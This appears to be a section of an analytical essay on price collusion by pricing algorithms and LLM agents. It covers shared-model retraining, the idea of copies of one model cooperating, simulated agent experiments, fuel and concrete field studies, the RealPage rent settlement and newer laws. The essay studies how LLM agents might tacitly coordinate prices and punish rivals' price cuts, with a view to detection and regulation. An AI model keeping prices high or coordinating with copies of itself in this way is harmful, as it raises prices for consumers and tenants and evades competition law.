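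Laboratory markets that combine people with pricing algorithms give mixed results. According to Collina and colleagues, two studies found that prices rose as more sellers used algorithms, while a third found that mixed markets could have lower prices than markets with only people, because people and algorithms had trouble coordinating. Field data on German petrol stations are consistent with the first two studies. Lee cites a study by Assad and co-authors in which margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

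### Two sellers that rent the same model

Firms that choose their software independently may still end up with the same model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that ask one pre-trained LLM whether to charge a high or a low price and follow its advice. The LLM has some underlying bias toward high prices, which each answer reflects more or less faithfully. The developer periodically retrains the model on the results, which makes it favour whichever recommendation has earned more.

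In the example market, if the two sellers' recommendations are unrelated, 1.47 always earns more on average than 1.92. If the recommendations always agree, the data contain only rounds in which both sellers charged 1.92 and earned 0.337, and rounds in which both charged 1.47 and earned 0.223. The high price then has the higher average profit, so retraining makes it a more likely recommendation. When each price comes up half the time, 1.92 has the higher average profit in the data if the sellers get the same recommendation in more than about 69% of rounds.

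Cao and Hu find a similar tipping point in how faithfully the LLM's answers reflect its preference in their model. Below a critical level of faithfulness, the LLM always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, either high or low prices can last, depending on the LLM's initial preference. If the answers reflect the preference perfectly, the market ends in full collusion unless the LLM began with no inclination towards high prices. Firms may set the LLM to answer as predictably as possible so that their prices are consistent and easy to explain, but this also makes its answers to competing firms more alike, which favours collusion. Retraining rarely, on large amounts of data, has a similar effect when the initial preference leans towards high prices, because it averages out chance variation that might have moved the LLM back towards low prices.

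No seller in this model monitors or punishes its rival, so the folk theorem's conditions on patience and monitoring don't apply. But the feedback requires the developer to train on its customers' pricing results, which some business contracts prohibit. The model also assumes that the LLM's advice doesn't depend on the market's history. Two real agents using the same LLM would each read their own sales records and notes, so their answers may diverge after the first few rounds.

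Copies of one model might also cooperate on purpose. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that agents built on the same base model are functionally similar, so an agent's own decision is evidence about what its copy will decide. In standard game theory, each seller ignores this evidence, takes the other's price as given and undercuts it. An agent that uses the evidence would reason that if it charges 1.92, its copy probably will too. In the two-price version of the market, such an agent would choose the high price if it thought there was more than about a 69% chance that its copy would make the same choice. This is the same figure as in the retraining example because the comparison of profits is the same. The sellers could cooperate this way without future rounds and without seeing each other's prices.

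The available pricing experiments do not show agents keeping prices up by reasoning from their similarity. The two DeepSeek agents that ignored the future were copies of one model, yet they settled at the competitive price. Reasoning from their similarity should have been enough to keep the price higher. But their prompts did not include the fact that the rival was a copy. An agent that learned this, or guessed it because its rival always set the same price, could behave differently.

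Renting from different companies makes the agents less alike but not fully independent. Their training texts overlap, and Cao and Hu point out that smaller models often learn from the outputs of leading ones, and that the people who rate answers during training apply similar standards of what is helpful and reasonable. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) show that, in a model of personalised prices, consumers do worse as competing firms' predictions become more correlated, whether because of similar training data or a shared pre-trained model.

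Lee's opening prices roughly measure how much the models have in common, because the agents set them before observing anything about one another.

| Model | Average opening price | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 0.70 |
| Claude | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 0.71 |

All 220 Gemini sellers opened at one price, and all 220 Claude sellers opened at another. Two shops that use the same one of these models therefore start out coordinated without exchanging any information. Opening prices from different companies' models differ by far more than the discount a seller would need to win most of the customers. All four models tend to start well above the competitive price of 1.33, which may be because they share training text or because the prompt set an upper limit of 5.00.

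A shared opening price does not imply a shared strategy. DeepSeek and GPT sellers, whose opening prices varied widely, faced rivals running the same model in the unmixed markets, yet the DeepSeek sellers ended near the competitive price in half of their runs and the GPT sellers never settled. Gemini and Claude sellers, which came from different developers and started 0.50 apart, reached the most profitable prices in the experiment.

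## Applying the checks to a real market

The LLM experiments all took place in simulated markets. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms started pricing with LLMs too recently for there to be public field data at scale. The field studies below cover people and older software, not LLM agents. They are still relevant to monitoring because in several of them a public authority changed what sellers could see of each other's prices.

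The table applies the monitoring checks to three kinds of market. The last column covers rents set with RealPage's software under the company's settlement with the US Justice Department.

| | Fuel stations and online shops | Negotiated supply contracts | Rents set through common software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a seller's agent sees | Every rival's posted price | Its own quotes, wins and losses | Its own records and rivals' advertised rents |
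| Delay | Minutes to hours | Until lost orders add up | Almost none for advertised rents |
| Noise | Very little | Heavy | Private discounts stay hidden |
| Closest theoretical case | Perfect monitoring | Private monitoring | Perfect for advertised rents, private for discounts |

The patience condition rules out very little in any of these markets, because at ordinary interest rates even a rivals' response that takes years can deter a price cut. The markets differ mainly in whether sellers can detect a price cut and identify who made it.

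### Fuel stations and online shops

A pricing agent that collects its rivals' posted prices every hour detects the exact size of each price cut and identifies the seller that made it. Online shops can hide some cuts in vouchers and member discounts, but otherwise this is the perfect monitoring that the basic folk theorem assumes, so high prices can be an equilibrium. Making posted prices easier to find can help both shoppers and sellers, and field studies disagree about who gains more.

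In 2012 Chile began requiring petrol stations to post their prices on a government website and to update them within 15 minutes of any change. The scheme started at different times in different places, which allowed Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, to estimate that it raised stations' margins by 9% on average. Margins rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched most for cheap fuel. Incomes were also higher in those areas, so poorer drivers probably bore more of the cost.

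Displaying prices had the opposite effect on Italian motorways. Chicago Booth's *How to drive down gas prices* summarises a study by Pradeep Chintagunta and Federico Rossi of roadside signs that display fuel prices. The average price fell by one euro cent per litre, about 20% of the stations' margins. Drivers pass these signs even if they aren't looking for a bargain, whereas a website helps only those who check it. That difference could explain much of the contrast, and it is consistent with Luco's finding about areas where drivers search a lot.

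The folk theorem does not easily explain the Chilean increase. Stations could already read their neighbours' signs, and at ordinary interest rates it hardly matters to a patient seller whether a rival responds within a day or 15 minutes. The website may have let stations follow more distant rivals or helped them settle on a common price.

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Assad and co-authors (2024) studied its effect on margins. They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price. Margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted it. In the 2020 working-paper version, the increase was 28% in local markets with two stations. Rivals' prices were already visible before the software arrived, so the change was in how stations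 responded to them. The study is therefore better evidence about which prices algorithms reach than about the effect of monitoring.

The example market shows why shoppers may gain little from transparency if sellers already collude. Suppose better information makes customers more willing to switch sellers, lowering the 0.25 in the demand formula to 0.15. The competitive price then drops by 0.17, from 1.47 to 1.30, but the monopoly price drops by only 0.05, from 1.92 to 1.87. The critical discount factor for the monopoly price barely moves, from 0.39 to 0.38, so sellers patient enough to sustain that price before could still do so.

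Erdemli (2025) reports a similar result for a retail fuel market with a price transparency policy. As more drivers became informed, margins and price differences between stations fell, but the major brands coordinated about as much as before. Erdemli estimated this with a model of the market after the policy began, rather than by comparing places with and without the policy, so the finding depends more on the model's assumptions than Luco's result does.

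An analyst of such a market can take monitoring as given and test whether the agents punish price cuts. A chain with many sites could cut its price for a day at a few sites chosen at random, then compare the prices of rivals near those sites with the prices of rivals near its other sites, since wholesale costs move all stations' prices together. As with the forced cuts in simulated markets, the test would need cuts of several sizes, and a rival's response would count as punishment only if it cut its price by more than its best reply would require.

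### Contracts negotiated in private

When a supplier quotes each business customer separately, its agent sees only its own quotes and which orders it won. A buyer may mention a rival's lower offer, but buyers have a reason to exaggerate. Under this kind of private monitoring, colluding without messages requires strategies that two separately built agents are unlikely to share. Rivals are therefore unlikely to punish discounts unless something makes those discounts visible.

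*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) studies the Danish market for ready-mixed concrete. Suppliers can deliver the concrete only about twenty miles before it hardens, and fewer than five production sites can usually serve a given customer. Suppliers posted rigid list prices but gave confidential discounts, which averaged between 25% and 31% for the two grades in the study. The Danish competition authority made these discounts visible in the 1990s.

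In October 1993 the authority decided to collect invoice prices from 18 sites in three regions. About once a quarter, it published each site's list price, average price and average of its five lowest prices, typically three months late. The authority hoped that building contractors would use the figures to shop around, but average prices for the two grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%. Prices of different suppliers in the same area also converged. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after finding that the gap between list and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

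Albaek and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- Demand was recovering from a recession, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994. But it was still below its 1991 level.
- Suppliers might have run out of capacity. In 1987, however, they had produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using about 41% of their production capacity and 62% of their delivery capacity.
- Costs might have risen, but wages and energy prices hardly changed and the price of cement fell.

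The regional pattern also supports their view that publication weakened competition. Prices rose most around Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local suppliers. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the figures covered only half the sites, and in Northern Jutland, where the suppliers were too far apart to compete much.

The study's main weakness is that its price series starts in January 1994, after the authority had announced its plan, so nobody can check whether prices were already rising. It also has no comparable group of suppliers whose prices stayed secret throughout, which a staggered scheme would have provided. Even so, the building cycle alone would not easily explain an increase ten times the rate of inflation, concentrated where the figures were most complete.

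By the delay formula, a three-month lag was too short to protect buyers. If a supplier began undercutting in February, its lower price would first appear in the April figures, which came out around July. At a discount rate of 10% a year, profit five months away is worth 96% of the same profit today. Four sellers of identical products can sustain a high price if that figure is at least 75%, so the delay would have to reach about three years to stop them. Brief price cuts between the sampled months could still escape notice.

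According to Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ settlement provides guidance on use of competitive information*, US agencies used to regard competitors' data more than three months old as unlikely to cause concern if a third party had also aggregated and anonymised them. The agencies withdrew the policy statements containing this guidance in 2023. The Danish figures were old enough but would have failed the other conditions because they named each site. A supplier could see who had cut its price, which probably mattered more than the figures' age.

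Researchers could repeat the Danish experiment with LLM agents. In each market, at least three agents would quote prices privately to a stream of customers for a few hundred rounds. Agents in some markets would then start to receive each seller's average price, while agents in the others would receive only the market average, which hides individual prices when there are three or more sellers. If agents use these averages to detect and punish price cuts, prices should rise more in the markets where agents see each seller's average.

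### Rents set through common software

RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, the software collects data from its users every night. The data include advertised rents as well as the rents tenants pay after discounts, lease expiration dates and the number of applicants.

The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents to each of them. Such an arrangement fails the "no shared channel" condition because one program receives nearly all of their data within a day. It most resembles the theoretical case of a shared pricing service that chooses what to tell its clients.

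The software's design could also keep rents up without any punishment. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the complaint alleged that recommendations could not go below a floor based on competitors' data but could go above the corresponding ceiling. If two sellers both follow software that never recommends undercutting, prices can stay high even if neither seller fears a price war.

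The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. Its main terms change what the software may use and recommend:

- When it calculates a rent, the software may not use competing landlords' nonpublic data, apart from narrow exceptions. One lets a building with less than two years of records borrow data from a building in a different metropolitan area.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
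- The models may not identify geographic effects narrower than a state.
- Landlords must be able to let recommendations fall below the floor as far as they may rise above the ceiling, and to reject any recommendation freely.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 19 May 2026). The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. WSOC-TV confirmed at the time that North Carolina's own case was continuing. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords, and a court in Tennessee has since approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026).

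### What a 12-month age limit can do

Suppose sellers could discover a rival's price cut only from data 12 months old. By the delay formula, grim trigger would then fail to sustain the monopoly price in the example market only if profit a year from now were worth less than about 39% of the same profit today. At an interest rate of 10%, it is worth 91%, so the threat of punishment would still work. The threat would fail only if the interest rate exceeded 150%, or if, at 10% interest, the chance that the two sellers would still be competing after a year were below about 43%.

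Apartment buildings compete with their neighbours for decades, so a 12-month delay is far too short to stop patient landlords from punishing each other. The same delay would work much better for short-lived products.

An LLM agent may discount the delay differently from its owner. If its prompt sets δ at 0.95 per round and it applies that value, profit delayed by 12 months is worth 54% of its current value when rounds are monthly, but only 7% when they are weekly. The threat could then deter an agent that reprices monthly but not one that reprices weekly, even if their landlords were equally patient.

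The settlement relies on the age limit much less than this calculation might suggest. The limit applies to training data, and the Justice Department chose it because 12 months is the most common lease length. Only about 7% of leases run longer, and the judgment treats lease data at least 16 months old as inactive, so the limit keeps current rents out of the models. The models also cannot pick out effects within a state, so they cannot be used to detect that a particular building has cut its rent. For private data, these restrictions and the ban on using rivals' data to calculate rents probably do more to prevent punishment than the delay does.

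Old data may still help landlords in other ways. A model trained on many owners' records can estimate how tenants respond to rents more accurately than one owner could, which might bring rents closer to the most profitable level without revealing any individual rent cut. It could also help a landlord compete by showing when a lower rent would fill an empty flat. The 12-month rule limits both uses by making the estimates less current.

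### What landlords' agents can still see

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) allows the use of public data of any age, including asking rents, publicly offered discounts, available units and anything a landlord would tell a prospective tenant who asked. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for another defendant, the landlord Willow Bridge, adds that information does not become nonpublic merely because a third party sells it by subscription.

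An LLM agent that reads listing websites could notice a cut in a rival's advertised rent on the same day, but it would miss a free month that the rival offered privately to one tenant. The theory suggests that landlords could sustain high advertised rents more easily than high final rents, much as the Danish concrete suppliers did with their list prices before the authority published their discounts.

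The American Antitrust Institute has three further objections:

1. RealPage may still collect private data, because the settlement restricts only their use.
2. Landlords may obtain rivals' private data themselves and enter them into the software. The judgment bars RealPage from training models on such entries or showing them to other owners, but the ban on using rivals' data to calculate rents does not clearly cover them.
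3. One set of pricing rules can align rents without any private data.

To illustrate the objection about common rules, the institute imagines that RealPage recommends a 20% increase to every landlord in an area. Each expects the others to have received similar advice, so each can safely raise its rents by 10%. In the example market, a 10% increase from the competitive price would bring both sellers' prices to 1.62 and raise each seller's profit from 0.223 to 0.279. The best undercut from that price would raise profit by less than 3% for one round, so the sellers would need little patience to keep the higher price. The settlement makes it easier for landlords to reject such advice, but many might not want to.

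Firms that use the same LLM could be in a similar position without a specialised vendor. The Willow Bridge judgment restricts products that generate rents or rent recommendations. Its definition of these products exempts general-purpose spreadsheets but does not mention general-purpose language models, so it is unclear how the judgment would treat a landlord who asks a chatbot what to charge.

A useful test would give all the LLM agents the data that the judgment allows and, in half of the markets, rivals' final rents as well. Each half should include markets where the landlords share a model and prompt and markets where they do not. If sharing a model raises rents as much as seeing rivals' final rents does, restricting data will solve only part of the problem.

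### Restricting one seller, and restricting prompts

Taking data away from a single seller can also weaken competition. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) studied petrol retailers after an antitrust settlement in which one firm lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices, and found that price competition weakened. They argue that a firm that cannot follow its rivals closely is in effect committed to its price, so the others gain less by starting a round of cuts, and margins rise.

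The example market allows the same outcome, since a seller that holds its price somewhat above 1.47 gives its rival a reason to price above 1.47 too. When one DeepSeek agent could not see its rival's price, average prices fell instead, but from the much higher level that fully informed pairs had reached. Hiding data from one seller may therefore lower a collusive price but raise a competitive one, so a regulator would need some idea of whether the current price is collusive.

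Rules about data also don't cover the agents' instructions. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes a small test in which two firms used Google's Gemini to decide how much of two products to make. Each firm specialised in a different product after two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but they had only partly specialised after five when it was about dominating the competition. Jain and Kiran call this specialisation market division, and propose that firms disclose their pricing prompts and test several wordings before using an agent.

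The test is weak evidence of collusion because it lasted only ten rounds and firms can specialise for reasons other than avoiding competition. The proposal has better support from the pricing experiments, where changing the prompt lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices more than hiding rivals' prices lowered Gemini's. The comparison is rough, but an inspector who checked only an agent's data would miss the prompt, which can affect prices at least as much. Disclosing the prompt would not reveal what price it produces, so the inspector would also have to run the agent.

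Some newer laws cover public data as well. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or not. It prohibits using such a method in a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices the method recommends. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 restricts landlords' use of software that collects and analyses several owners' data to recommend rents. Both laws target shared tools, so two shops that each built their own agent and let it read the other's website would probably fall outside them.

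Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it would be for an employee, so it could not excuse a cartel by blaming its software. But the EU's ban on cartels applies only to agreements or concerted practices, and firms may adapt independently to the prices they observe. Two separately built agents could therefore keep their prices at 1.80 by watching each other's posted prices, and even punish price cuts, without necessarily breaking the ban.
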